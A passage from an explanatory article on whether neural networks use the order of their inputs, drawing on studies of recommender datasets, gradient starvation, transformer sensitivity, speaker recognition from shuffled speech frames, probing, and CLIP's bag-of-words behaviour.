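| Zvuk | Music | 5.05 |
| Shakespeare | Letters | 5.09 |
| MegaMarket | Online shopping | 10.87 |
| Taobao | Online shopping | 13.00 |

Taobao is the most sensitive to order of the datasets here, although order hardly helps to predict whether a user will pay. Surkov and colleagues report that Taobao and MegaMarket contain long runs of identical events. Someone who has just looked at five pairs of shoes will probably look at another, so the latest clicks predict the next one very well. Shuffling breaks up these runs, but it doesn't change how many times the user clicked or what they looked at, and that information may be enough to predict a payment.

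The bank and retail datasets are much less sensitive to order, even in forecasting. One reason may be that customers' habits change little, so the mix of past events predicts the mix of future ones. Surkov and colleagues measured this stability with a staticity index, which is close to 1 when different parts of a sequence contain similar proportions of each kind of event. It is 0.84 for MBD and 0.36 for Zvuk. Order can still matter when the mix is stable. The index is 0.80 for Shakespeare because letter proportions stay much the same throughout a speech, but predicting the next letter depends heavily on the letters just before it.

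## Why training can leave useful order information unused

The recommender LLaRA gained nothing from the order of shopping histories, although SASRec benefited from it on the same datasets. LLaRA uses a large language model, which can process order, so its failure to use order here is probably due to what it learned from the task. Research on how networks learn suggests several ways training can have this effect. Speaker recognition is a good test of these explanations because rhythm and intonation differ between people, yet some networks recognise voices as well from shuffled recordings as from intact ones.

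### Simple statistics come first

Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) describes one form of it in image classifiers. Early in training, the classifiers rely on the average value of each pixel and on how pairs of pixels vary together. They use relations among three or more pixels only later.

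*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested this by editing small photographs from ten categories. The edits changed each picture as little as possible while making the averages and pairwise relations of its pixel values match those of another category. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited pictures to that other category. By the end of training, the edits had much less effect.

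Belrose and colleagues also extended the idea to text. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is a vector with a single 1, and we join a text's vectors end to end, then the averages of the coordinates and the relations between them are equivalent to n-gram frequencies. To see when language models learn these frequencies, they generated nonsense text that matched real text only in how common each token was, and other text that also matched how common each bigram (pair of adjacent tokens) was. They then measured how well the Pythia language models predicted both kinds of text at different points in training. Loss reached its low point on the first kind before the second, and on both within the first few hundred steps.

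Pythia learned how common each token is, which doesn't involve order, before it learned which tokens tend to follow which. It learned these order-dependent bigram statistics soon afterward, so the delay cannot explain why a fully trained model would ignore order.

The delay is longer for patterns that involve many tokens. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made imitations of a collection of short stories that preserved only interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens. They trained a small BERT-type model on the real stories and tested it on the imitations. Its loss improved little after 10,000 steps on the 3-token version and after 30,000 on the 9-token version, but was still falling at 100,000 steps on the 33-token version. The sampling method may have left some other correlations in the imitations.

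A classifier that stops training early may therefore lack rules that depend on many elements at once. But such rules need not involve order, and some rules about order are very simple. In the earlier example, where the label is whether event A comes before event B, a model that receives positions can subtract A's position from B's, which is just a weighted sum of its inputs, and check the sign. Checking whether a review contains both "not" and "good" ignores order but requires combining two words.

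Frequency may matter as well as simplicity. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, suggests that networks may just learn the most frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in real data. On that view, a model would learn even a simple rule about order late if few training sequences required it.

### Gradient starvation

A model that learns the contents of its inputs first may not go on to learn their order. One reason is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

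The cause is the loss function that most classifiers use. For two classes, let the label y be 1 or −1 and let f(x) be the model's score. The margin m = y f(x) is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and a small increase in the margin reduces it at the rate

1 / (1 + eᵐ)

An example's gradient weight multiplies its effect on every parameter of the model. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.018 at m = 4. Once a model has used a sequence's words to reach a margin of 4, that sequence has about 1/28 of the influence it had at m = 0 on everything else the model could learn, including how to use order.

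How much influence is left over a whole dataset? Suppose the contents suggest the right label in a share p of the training sequences and the wrong one in the rest, which are the conflict cases. Order always gives the right label, but the model has so far learned only from the contents. The loss is then lowest when the margin is log(p/(1 − p)) on ordinary sequences and the negative of that on conflict cases. The gradient weights come to 1 − p and p, so the average pull towards using order is

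p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

| Contents suggest the right label | Weight of an ordinary sequence | Weight of a conflict case | Average pull towards order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

Gradient starvation is thus worst when the contents predict the label almost perfectly. If they predict it in every case, the margins can keep growing, and the gradient that would teach the model to use order shrinks towards zero. Contrastive image-text training may create a similar problem, because a model can usually match a picture to its caption without using word order.

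Conflict cases counter the effect because the model gets them wrong and their weights stay high. In the 90% row, they make up a tenth of the data but supply half of the pull. Raising their share from 1% to 10% makes the total pull nine times as strong. The choice of training examples can also determine which of two rules a model learns when both involve word order. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), a study of English syntax, attributes a model's preference between a rule based on linear order and one based on grammatical structure to the characteristics of the training data.

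According to the calculation, a model should learn order slowly. A simple linear model would eventually learn to use it, as long as some conflict cases remain. But training may stop first, and a large network can memorise a few conflict cases one by one, which reduces their weights without teaching the network anything about order.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) analysed the effect mathematically in *Gradient Starvation*, using a simplified, very wide network with two features. They proved that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In a small experiment, they gave a network points from two classes that formed interlocking curves. When they moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard remedies for overfitting made no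 difference.

"Gradient Starvation" proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on the squares of the network's output scores. The penalty stops the margins from growing large, so ordinary examples keep some influence on training. The paper tests it on handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, a classifier based on the digits' shapes could score at most 75%.

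| Training method | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network with spectral decoupling still learned colour, but was less confident in it, so shape could determine the network's answer when the two disagreed. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy on the training images was higher than colour or shape could provide, so it had probably memorised some of the exceptions. These figures overstate the benefit of spectral decoupling because Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings for every method using the test images.

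Another experiment used celebrity photographs in which conflict cases were rare, with blond men making up only 0.85% of the training data. An ordinary network recognised hair colour with 94.6% accuracy overall but only 40.4% for blond men. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy for blond men to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%.

None of these experiments involved order, but they make it plausible that a good clue in the contents can prevent a network from learning to use order. A direct test would have to vary the share of conflict cases in a set of sequences. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful, because a network that ignores weaker clues is less likely to overfit if the dominant clue remains reliable on new data.

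Other changes to training may help too. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that sharpness-aware minimisation, an alternative to ordinary gradient descent, makes transformers learn different patterns at more similar rates.

### Transformers and low-sensitivity functions

A function has low sensitivity if changing one element of its input seldom changes its output. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) found in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* that transformers favour such functions more than LSTMs do. In untrained networks with weights drawn at random from a wide range, transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, while LSTMs did so less often. With the small starting weights that researchers normally use, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers'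 was slightly lower.

They then trained both kinds of network on 40-bit strings with random labels and on two collections of film reviews. Sensitivity rose during training in every case. On the bit strings, the transformers fitted all the labels with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did, but on the reviews they did not end up consistently less sensitive. The transformers' bias toward less sensitive functions is therefore well supported for bit strings, but it is uncertain whether it extends to real labels.

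The same study shows that a preference for low sensitivity is different from a preference for ignoring order. It tested parity, the earlier example of a highly sensitive function that ignores order, and sparse parity, which depends on where the 1s are because it is determined by whether the number of 1s in a few fixed positions is even.

| Task on 40 bits | Depends on order? | Bits whose change flips the label | Transformer | LSTM |
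|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | No | 40 | Fails | Learns it |
| Parity of 4 fixed bits | Yes | 4 | Learns it | Near chance on new strings |

Transformers failed on the task where order doesn't matter but learned the one that requires positions, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. They also learned to copy the bit at a fixed position in strings of up to 700 bits, while LSTMs became unreliable at greater lengths.

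*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the shape of the loss. A transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be at a very steep minimum, where small changes to its weights cause large errors. For parity, the minimum gets steeper as the strings get longer.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) replaced average sensitivity with a more exact condition, based on the number of strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, and neither does the first-bit function, despite its low average sensitivity. Majority has a huge number. They proved that functions with too few of these strings take up essentially none of the space of possible weights once the inputs are long enough, so a randomly initialized model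 will almost certainly not compute one of them.

This doesn't support a bias against order, because although it excludes a function that depends on order (first bit) and allows one that does not (majority), it also excludes parity, which ignores order. Moreover, a function that tests whether the first half of a string contains more 1s than the second half depends on order, yet it has the same sensitivities as majority, because flipping every bit in the second half turns it into majority. The proof also concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't contradict the success that Bhattamishra and colleagues had with fixed positions in strings of a few hundred bits.

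The bias toward low sensitivity could still matter indirectly. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that when noise corrupts the inputs, the best predictor is often less sensitive than the true rule. A learner that favours low sensitivity then tends to learn that predictor, even when it could have found the true rule from the data. If a dataset records the order of events unreliably, a transformer might therefore miss a sensitive rule about order, but it would be just as likely to miss an equally sensitive rule about contents.

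### Recognising speakers from shuffled speech

It seems that order should help in speaker recognition. A network usually receives a recording as a series of frames, each showing the strength of different frequencies at one brief moment. A single frame contains information about the timbre of the voice, but rhythm and intonation extend over many frames. These also differ from person to person, and people use them to recognise voices, especially in difficult conditions. A study from 2009 suggested that automatic systems could make a tenth as many errors if they used them too. Several researchers had credited the success of newer networks to rhythm and intonation without testing whether the networks used them.

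Neururer, Dellwo and Stadelmann (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Speaker Recognition*, carried out that test. They used TIMIT, which contains clean studio recordings of 630 people each reading ten sentences of about three seconds. They prepared one-second segments in three ways: intact, with the frames shuffled within the segment, and with frames drawn at random from the whole sentence. They trained a separate copy of each network on each kind of segment, then tested every copy on all three kinds.

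The networks had to decide whether two recordings came from the same person. Their score was the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. The table shows the results for a recurrent network whose designers had believed it captured rhythm and intonation.

| Trained on | Tested on intact segments | Tested on frames shuffled within segments | Tested on frames from the whole sentence |
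|---|---|---|---|
| Intact segments | 3.53% | 3.90% | 4.19% |
| Frames shuffled within segments | 4.00% | 3.54% | 3.89% |
| Frames from the whole sentence | 3.99% | 3.66% | 3.78% |

When the recurrent network is retrained on shuffled frames, the gap is 0.01 percentage points, well within the variation between training runs. When the frames are shuffled only at test time, the gap is still just 0.37 points, so the network made almost no use of their order.

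Results for the other networks were less consistent. A convolutional network's error rate rose from 6.4% to 11.9% when only the test segments were shuffled, but fell to 5.8% after retraining on shuffled frames. This network depended on the usual order without benefiting from it. A ResNet, which is a larger convolutional network, had an error rate of 5.0% on intact speech and 5.8% after retraining on shuffled speech. That difference is several times the variation between runs, so the conclusion that these networks ignore timing on clean recordings is slightly too strong.

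Neururer and colleagues tested an even simpler method that ignores the order of the frames. They averaged all of a speaker's training frames into a single spectrum and compared recordings with it. This baseline beat the convolutional network, which shows how much information the frames carry without their order. The baseline may have had an advantage because it kept full frequency detail, which the network's pooling reduced.

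Neururer and colleagues call the networks' behaviour "deep cheating". They suggest that using timbre reduces the loss so quickly that training cannot then switch to other features. This explanation combines simplicity bias with something like gradient starvation, but it remains a conjecture because they did not measure gradients.

#### Harder recordings and weaker timbre

If the networks were leaving timing unused because the frames contained easier clues, they should use timing more on harder recordings. Neururer and colleagues therefore repeated the test on VoxCeleb, which contains over a million recordings of celebrities with background noise and other voices. They also altered the TIMIT recordings in two ways to make timbre less useful. One version reduced each voice to noise in four broad frequency bands. In the other, a speech synthesiser read every sentence in the same artificial voice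 but kept the original speaker's timing and changes in loudness.

The table compares networks trained and tested on intact segments with those trained and tested on segments whose frames were shuffled. Fast ResNet is a more recent network designed for VoxCeleb.

| Recordings | Convolutional | Recurrent | ResNet | Fast ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, intact | 6.4% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 12.2% |
| TIMIT, shuffled | 5.8% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
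| VoxCeleb, intact | 25.8% | 20.7% | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| VoxCeleb, shuffled | 28.5% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Four-band noise, intact | 32.6% | 19.3% | 21.1% | 24.7% |
| Four-band noise, shuffled | 31.2% | 21.0% | 23.3% | 21.2% |
| One synthetic voice, intact | 46.2% | 40.4% | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| One synthetic voice, shuffled | 45.7% | 41.5% | 41.6% | 40.4% |

On VoxCeleb, order helped every network. The best one made almost three times as many errors when it was trained on shuffled frames. So at least some networks learn to use order when the data are plentiful and difficult.

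However, the gap doesn't show that they used rhythm or intonation, because a full shuffle also breaks up the rapid changes between frames as the mouth moves from sound to sound. These changes may identify a speaker or help separate a voice from background noise. Shuffling intact blocks of a few tenths of a second would preserve most of these changes but disrupt longer patterns.

Weakening timbre, the easier clue, was not enough to make these networks learn timing well. On four-band noise, the recurrent network and the ResNet did about two points better with intact order, but the other two did better with shuffled frames. With one synthetic voice, all four performed fairly close to chance, and intact order lowered their error rates by at most 1.3 points.

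### Whether timing has much to add

Perhaps the networks did not use timing because it provides little useful information in such short recordings. One second of speech contains only a few syllables, too few to show someone's habitual rhythm or the intonation of a whole sentence.

Timing alone can help distinguish speakers. *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification* (Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi, 2024) compared people only by their average duration for each speech sound. The equal error rate was about 40% with one audiobook recording and 2.5% with 60. *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (2025), by the same researchers, used a network trained on the full sequence of sounds and their durations. Its error rate was 24.2% with one recording. With eight, it was 1.8%, compared with 26.0% for average durations.

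Timing therefore does identify speakers, given enough speech. The figures may be too high, because each series also included which sounds the person had said. Recordings from the same audiobook may share names and vocabulary, so the network could have recognised the book as well as the reader.

Mehlman, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Rhythm Features for Speaker Identification*, limited that clue. Their transformer received only the letter being spoken in each 20-millisecond frame, and each position could attend to only two neighbours on either side. It identified 39% of recordings from 1,166 audiobook readers, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. On VoxCeleb, which has 1,251 speakers, it identified 3.3%. Mehlman and colleagues attribute the difference to people varying their rhythm more from one occasion to another when they are not reading aloud.

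Rhythm is an unlikely explanation for the gap that Neururer and colleagues found on VoxCeleb, because order helped their networks most on the kind of speech in which rhythm identifies people least well. Rapid changes between neighbouring frames are a more likely explanation.

Mehlman and colleagues also added their rhythm network to two standard systems that already recognised over 96% of the speakers. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.3 points in all four comparisons. Either the standard systems already captured rhythm, or rhythm had nothing useful to add. The standard systems made so few errors that the experiment could hardly have shown a large gain, and Mehlman and colleagues suggest testing noisy or low-quality recordings instead.

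For clean one-second segments, the simplest explanation is that the frames themselves contain nearly everything the networks could use. If so, the TIMIT result reflects a label that can be predicted with little order information, rather than a failure of training. The case for a training failure is stronger with the synthetic voice, where timing was one of the few clues left, but short segments limited what the networks could learn there too.

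A shuffled recording also retains some information about intonation and timing, although it loses the melody and rhythm. *Revisiting MFCCs* (2025) reports evidence that the spectral features of a frame are related to the pitch and loudness of the voice at that moment, so a network could estimate a speaker's usual pitch from frames in any order. Shuffling also preserves the share of time the speaker spends on each kind of sound or in silence.

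Order matters more when the output is a sequence. *Interpretable Modeling of Articulatory Temporal Dynamics from real-time MRI for Phoneme Recognition* (2025) describes models that identify speech sounds from video of the mouth and throat. Retraining them on shuffled frames increased their errors with every type of video input. In *Is Text All You Need?*, Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that frame order also affects the output of a language model that transcribes speech and recognises emotions. They changed the input of an already trained model, so their result does not show whether a model could learn to recognise emotions without order.

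Even when adding rhythm and intonation improves a model, timing may not be the reason. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) examined systems that detect when a speaker has finished a turn. It added measurements of rhythm and intonation to a speech recogniser's internal representations, then shifted the measurements in time, which destroys their relation to the end of the turn but preserves information about who is speaking. When the system worked from the raw sound, the shift removed almost all of the improvement, which shows that the improvement came from timing. Deeper in the recogniser, the measurements helped much less, and the remaining improvement came from identifying the speaker.

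## Whether order that the answer ignores is still in the representation

A speaker-recognition network that scores equally well on shuffled frames may still hold the frames' order in its internal vectors. Comparing its scores on intact and shuffled recordings cannot settle this, because the scores depend only on its answers. It helps to separate three claims:

- Order is readable if a classifier can recover it from the representation.
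- Order is used if changing the order information inside the model changes the model's answers.
- Order is needed if no model can do the task as well without it.

Suppose an encoder turns each sentence about a lawsuit into two numbers, t and o. The number t measures how much legal vocabulary the sentence contains, and o is +1 if "customer" comes before "bank" and −1 otherwise. A classifier then computes the score 3t + 0·o. The order of the two words can be read from o, but the classifier gives o no weight. This does no harm if the label is the topic, which doesn't depend on order, but if the label is who sued whom, the classifier does no better than guessing, even though its input contains the answer.

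### Probes and their controls

A probe tests whether information, such as which of two words came first, can be read from a model's representation. A high score has several possible explanations, and each needs a different control to rule it out.

| Possible explanation for a high score | Control |
|---|---|
| The words themselves suggest their order | Give the probe the words without the sentence vector |
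| The probe memorised particular combinations | Test it on combinations missing from its training data |
| The encoder's design makes order readable before any training | Probe an untrained copy of the encoder |
| Learning about contents makes order readable as a by-product | Probe an encoder that learned only to report contents |

Like the probes of BERT, these controls cannot show that the model uses the information. To find out whether it does, we have to change or remove the information inside the model and see whether its answers change.

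A low score is also hard to interpret. Most probes are linear, so they can only detect information that a weighted sum of the coordinates reveals. If two coordinates have the same sign exactly when word A came first, a small network can detect the order even though a linear probe can't. But a powerful probe may compute the order from information such as word identities and positions, and its success is then weak evidence of what the encoder computed.

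### Averaged and recurrent sentence vectors

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016), an early study with good controls, compared two ways of turning a Wikipedia sentence into one vector. One averaged the vectors of the sentence's words. The other used an LSTM autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the sentence into a vector and a decoder network reproduces the sentence from that vector. The probe received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words in the sentence, and predicted which word came first. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

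With 1,000 numbers per vector, the LSTM's vectors gave 91% accuracy. The averages gave 70%, even though an average is the same in any word order. To find out why, Adi and colleagues ran the probe again without the sentence vector. For the averages, accuracy fell by only about three points, so most of the 70% came from general patterns in English word order, such as "the" usually preceding a noun. The remaining three points may come from the other words in the sentence, which can make one order likelier. For the LSTM, removing the sentence vector caused a large drop in accuracy.

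They also shuffled the words of every sentence, so that the probes could no longer guess the order from the usual patterns of English. The accuracy of the probe on the averages fell to chance, because an average of word vectors is the same in any order. The accuracy of the probe on the LSTM's vectors fell only slightly, although the LSTM had trained on normal sentences. The LSTM had evidently learned a general way to store order, which its training required, because a decoder cannot reproduce a sentence from a vector that lacks the order of its words.

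The decoder did much worse on the shuffled sentences. Its BLEU score, which measures how closely the output matches the original, fell from 32.5 to 8.2. So order could still be read from the vectors, but the decoder, which had been trained to use it, could no longer use it well.

An average of word vectors can also carry unintended information, such as the length of the sentence. A probe used the averages to sort sentences into eight length bands with up to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common band. Adi and colleagues attribute this to the norm of the averaged vector. If word vectors are independent, with a mean of zero and a mean squared norm of σ², then the average of n of them has an expected squared norm of σ²/n, so the average for a 20-word sentence has about half the norm of the average for a five-word sentence.

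### Contrastive training

The longest argument about readable and used order concerns models that match images with text, such as OpenAI's CLIP. These models have one encoder for images and another for captions, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training takes a batch of N images with their captions and computes the similarity sᵢⱼ between every image i and every caption j. For each image, the loss is

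−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where τ is a scale that the model also learns. The loss is small when an image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch. A matching loss does the same for each caption over all the images.

Whether this kind of training rewards word order depends on which other captions are in the batch. A caption encoder that ignores order gives "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" the same vector. If both are in the batch, the model can assign the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss on that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the other captions are about kitchens and trains, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero without any use of order. If one image in a thousand has a reordered caption like this in its batch, ignoring order adds about 0.0007 to the average loss per image. These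 captions are the conflict cases for this training, and they are rare in ordinary collections of web images.

### Captions with the same words

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, tested CLIP and three similar models on ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases based on real photographs. In the relation test, a model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the attribute test, it chooses between pairs such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing gives 50% accuracy on both tests.

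CLIP scored 63% on relations and 62% on attributes. BLIP scored 88% on attributes but no better than CLIP on relations, and it gave the caption in which the grass eats the horse a probability of 81%. Flava scored about 25% on relations. A model that ignored order would give the right and wrong captions the same similarity and score 50%. Flava's vectors therefore respond to order, but they usually give the wrong caption the higher similarity.

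In two further tests, the models chose between a caption and four rearrangements of it. CLIP picked the original 46% of the time on COCO captions and 59% on Flickr30k captions. These scores are poor for an easy task, but they are more than twice the 20% expected from guessing. CLIP therefore tends to behave like a bag-of-words model but isn't literally one.

Nobody had noticed this earlier because the usual test for these models is retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image among thousands. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in every caption and repeated the test. The table shows how often the top result was correct for the 5,000 images in COCO's test set.

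| Model | Intact captions | Shuffled captions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3% | 34.1% |
| Flava | 45.4% | 33.8% |
| X-VLM | 79.1% | 63.3% |
| BLIP | 81.4% | 69.0% |

They call most of these losses marginal, which is too mild for CLIP's loss of about a third of its score. Part of that loss may occur because shuffled text is unfamiliar to the model. Still, CLIP finds the right caption among thousands a third of the time with the words in random order, so it plainly needs little word order for retrieval.

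Later models of this kind behave similarly. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 video-search queries through seven of them. Reducing a query to its nouns or keywords changed the results considerably, and shuffling the reduced query had a smaller effect. They did not shuffle whole sentences, which have more grammar to disrupt than a list of keywords.

#### Rearranged captions as training examples

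One remedy for batches that lack rival captions is to add them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, pairing every caption with a false version in which some words or phrases were swapped. When the two captions differ only in order, an encoder that ignores order scores them equally, so its loss on that image is at least 0.69. They also added similar photographs to each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations and 71% on attributes, and it chose the original caption 86% of the time on COCO and 91% on Flickr30k. Its performance on ordinary image classification hardly changed.

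Results vary widely between individual relations, which the average doesn't show. The table compares CLIP, NegCLIP, and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the same captions as NegCLIP but without the false twins.

| Relation | CLIP | Fine-tuned, no false twins | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 47% | 88% | 99% |
| holding | 58% | 79% | 97% |
| on | 52% | 58% | 86% |
| in front of | 54% | 70% | 75% |
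| behind | 56% | 34% | 29% |
| to the left of | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| to the right of | 49% | 50% | 50% |

NegCLIP did best where common sense is enough to pick the right caption, as with a person wearing a hat. It gained nothing on left and right, where both captions are equally plausible and only the photograph shows which is correct. Those two relations make up nearly two thirds of the cases, but the 81% is an average that gives every relation the same weight. If every case had the same weight, NegCLIP could not have scored above about 63%.

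### Tests that a model can pass without the image

A model that has learned which captions sound plausible can pass many of these tests without using the picture, because false captions such as "the grass is eating the horse" are implausible. Those made by shuffling are also ungrammatical. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two text-only models, one that scores a sentence's plausibility and one that scores its grammar. Each chose the caption with the higher score. At least one of them beat all 17 CLIP models on nine out of ten existing tests.

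Hsieh and colleagues designed their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, to prevent this. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible false captions, and people removed any that happened to fit the picture. The researchers then measured the differences in plausibility and grammar between each true caption and its false partner. They kept equal numbers of examples in which the true caption scored higher by a given amount and in which it scored lower by the same amount. Both text-only models fell to about 50% accuracy on the remaining 7,512 examples.

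For comparison, Hsieh and colleagues also made false captions for the same COCO pictures by the older rules.

| Test | CLIP | Fine-tuned, no false twins | NegCLIP | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older rules: words exchanged | 71.6% | 68.8% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Older rules: words shuffled | 72.1% | 63.0% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| SugarCrepe: words exchanged | 63.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| SugarCrepe: words replaced | 80.8% | 84.8% | 85.4% | 98.7% |
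| SugarCrepe: words added | 75.1% | 85.6% | 87.3% | 99.0% |

Training on false captions raised NegCLIP's score on swapped words by about 26 points on the older tests, whose false captions were generated by rules, but by only 4.5 points on SugarCrepe. Most of its apparent progress on the older tests therefore came from recognising odd captions.

This objection weakens the case for the remedy much more than the case against CLIP. The original models also did worst on SugarCrepe when words were exchanged. None of the 17 scored above 68% when the exchanged words were objects or above 75% when they were attributes, and the largest, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 62% on objects. CLIP had done poorly on ARO even though choosing the most plausible caption would have been enough to solve much of it.

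### Binding within each encoder

When CLIP fails to match pictures with captions, its vectors may lack information about which attribute belongs to which object (called binding), or they may contain it in a form that the comparison between image and caption does not use. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) argue for the second explanation in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*.

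They used computer-generated pictures in which they controlled every combination of object and attribute. CLEVR has coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. PUG:SPAR has animals in various colours and materials, but certain attributes appear only on the left and others only on the right. Their own dataset, PUG:SPARE, removes this link between attribute and position. Each picture has two objects and a caption such as "red cube and blue sphere".

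When CLIP chose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, its accuracy was close to chance. The researchers then trained a linear probe for each kind of object to predict its attribute, such as the colour of the cube. One set of probes used only image vectors, and another used only caption vectors. The test data contained only combinations that did not appear in the training data.

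| Dataset | Matching image to caption | Probe on image vectors | Probe on caption vectors | Most a strict bag allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% | about 56% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 50% |

The last column is a correction to the baselines that Koishigarina and colleagues give, which are 12%, 25% and 12%. Those figures assume guessing among all the attributes in the dataset, but a bag does better than that. If a picture's bag contains red and blue, the cube must be one or the other. In PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, two objects never share an attribute, so a bag leaves an even choice. In CLEVR they share a colour in one combination out of eight, and then the bag gives the answer away. The expected accuracy is

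1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 9/16

or about 56%. The probes far exceed these limits, so CLIP's vectors are not bags of attributes and objects.

Binding becomes harder to decode from images as the number of objects increases. With up to ten objects, probe accuracy on CLEVR captions stayed above 80%, while accuracy on images fell from about 90% to about 60%. Objects in an image can overlap, whereas a caption describes each one in separate words.

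Another of their experiments is weaker evidence of binding than it looks. A classifier on CLIP's image vectors had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was over 80% accurate with as many as 35 objects, and the researchers conclude that the vectors must bind "red" to "sphere". But a classifier could also solve the task from a bag that recorded only the number of each colour and shape, by subtracting the number of green objects from the number of spheres. The difference is one if the red sphere is present and zero if it isn't. Exact counts are hard to keep for 35 objects, but not for five or ten.

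#### Encoders trained as bags of words

Koishigarina and colleagues also ran the control for by-products. They trained encoders of CLIP's design from random weights on CLEVR to report which colours were present, but not which object had which colour. Probes recovered the colour of a given object with 66% accuracy from the image vectors and 85% from the caption vectors. They treat the gap between these scores and CLIP's as confirmation that bag-of-words models lack the structure needed for binding.

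The result only partly supports that conclusion. Both scores exceed the 56% that a strict bag allows, so these encoders retained some binding even though their training never rewarded it. The control covers 29 of the 44 points between a strict bag and CLIP for captions, but only 10 of the 40 for images. The evidence that CLIP's own training made binding more readable is therefore good for images and weaker for captions.

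In a follow-up study, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) probed encoders with random weights. They used a stricter measure, which counts a scene as correct only if every object present ranks above every absent combination. The untrained encoders scored 60% on text and 71% on images, compared with 100% and 96% for CLIP.

Even without training, a transformer mixes each word's vector with its position, and an image encoder mixes the colours and edges in each patch. Different inputs therefore get different vectors, and when those vectors have hundreds of coordinates, a linear probe can often tell them apart. So a high probe score on its own is poor evidence that a model has learned anything about order or structure.

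### Why the match fails

Although both encoders contain binding, CLIP can't use it to match images with captions, partly because the two encoders store it differently. A linear probe has a direction in the vector space for "the cube is red". Koishigarina and colleagues compared these directions for images and captions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was only 0.20 on CLEVR, 0.18 on PUG:SPAR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. CLIP's matching score is also a cosine similarity, so binding information stored in unrelated directions contributes almost nothing to it.

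They then left both encoders frozen and trained one matrix, A, to transform the caption vectors before the comparison, which changed the score from f(image) · f(caption) to f(image) · A f(caption). The training data included captions with swapped attributes. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The similarity between the probes' directions rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. A matrix cannot add information to a vector, so the caption vectors must already have contained the information needed for the match.

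In CLEVR, the map worked equally well without the deliberately exchanged captions. The dataset has only 192 combinations of two objects, so ordinary batches probably contain many captions that differ only in binding. This fits the contrastive-training explanation, in which rival captions matter whatever their source.

On photographs and natural captions, the recovery is much less complete.

| Test | CLIP | Matrix, ordinary captions | Matrix, rearranged captions added | NegCLIP |
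|---|---|---|---|---|
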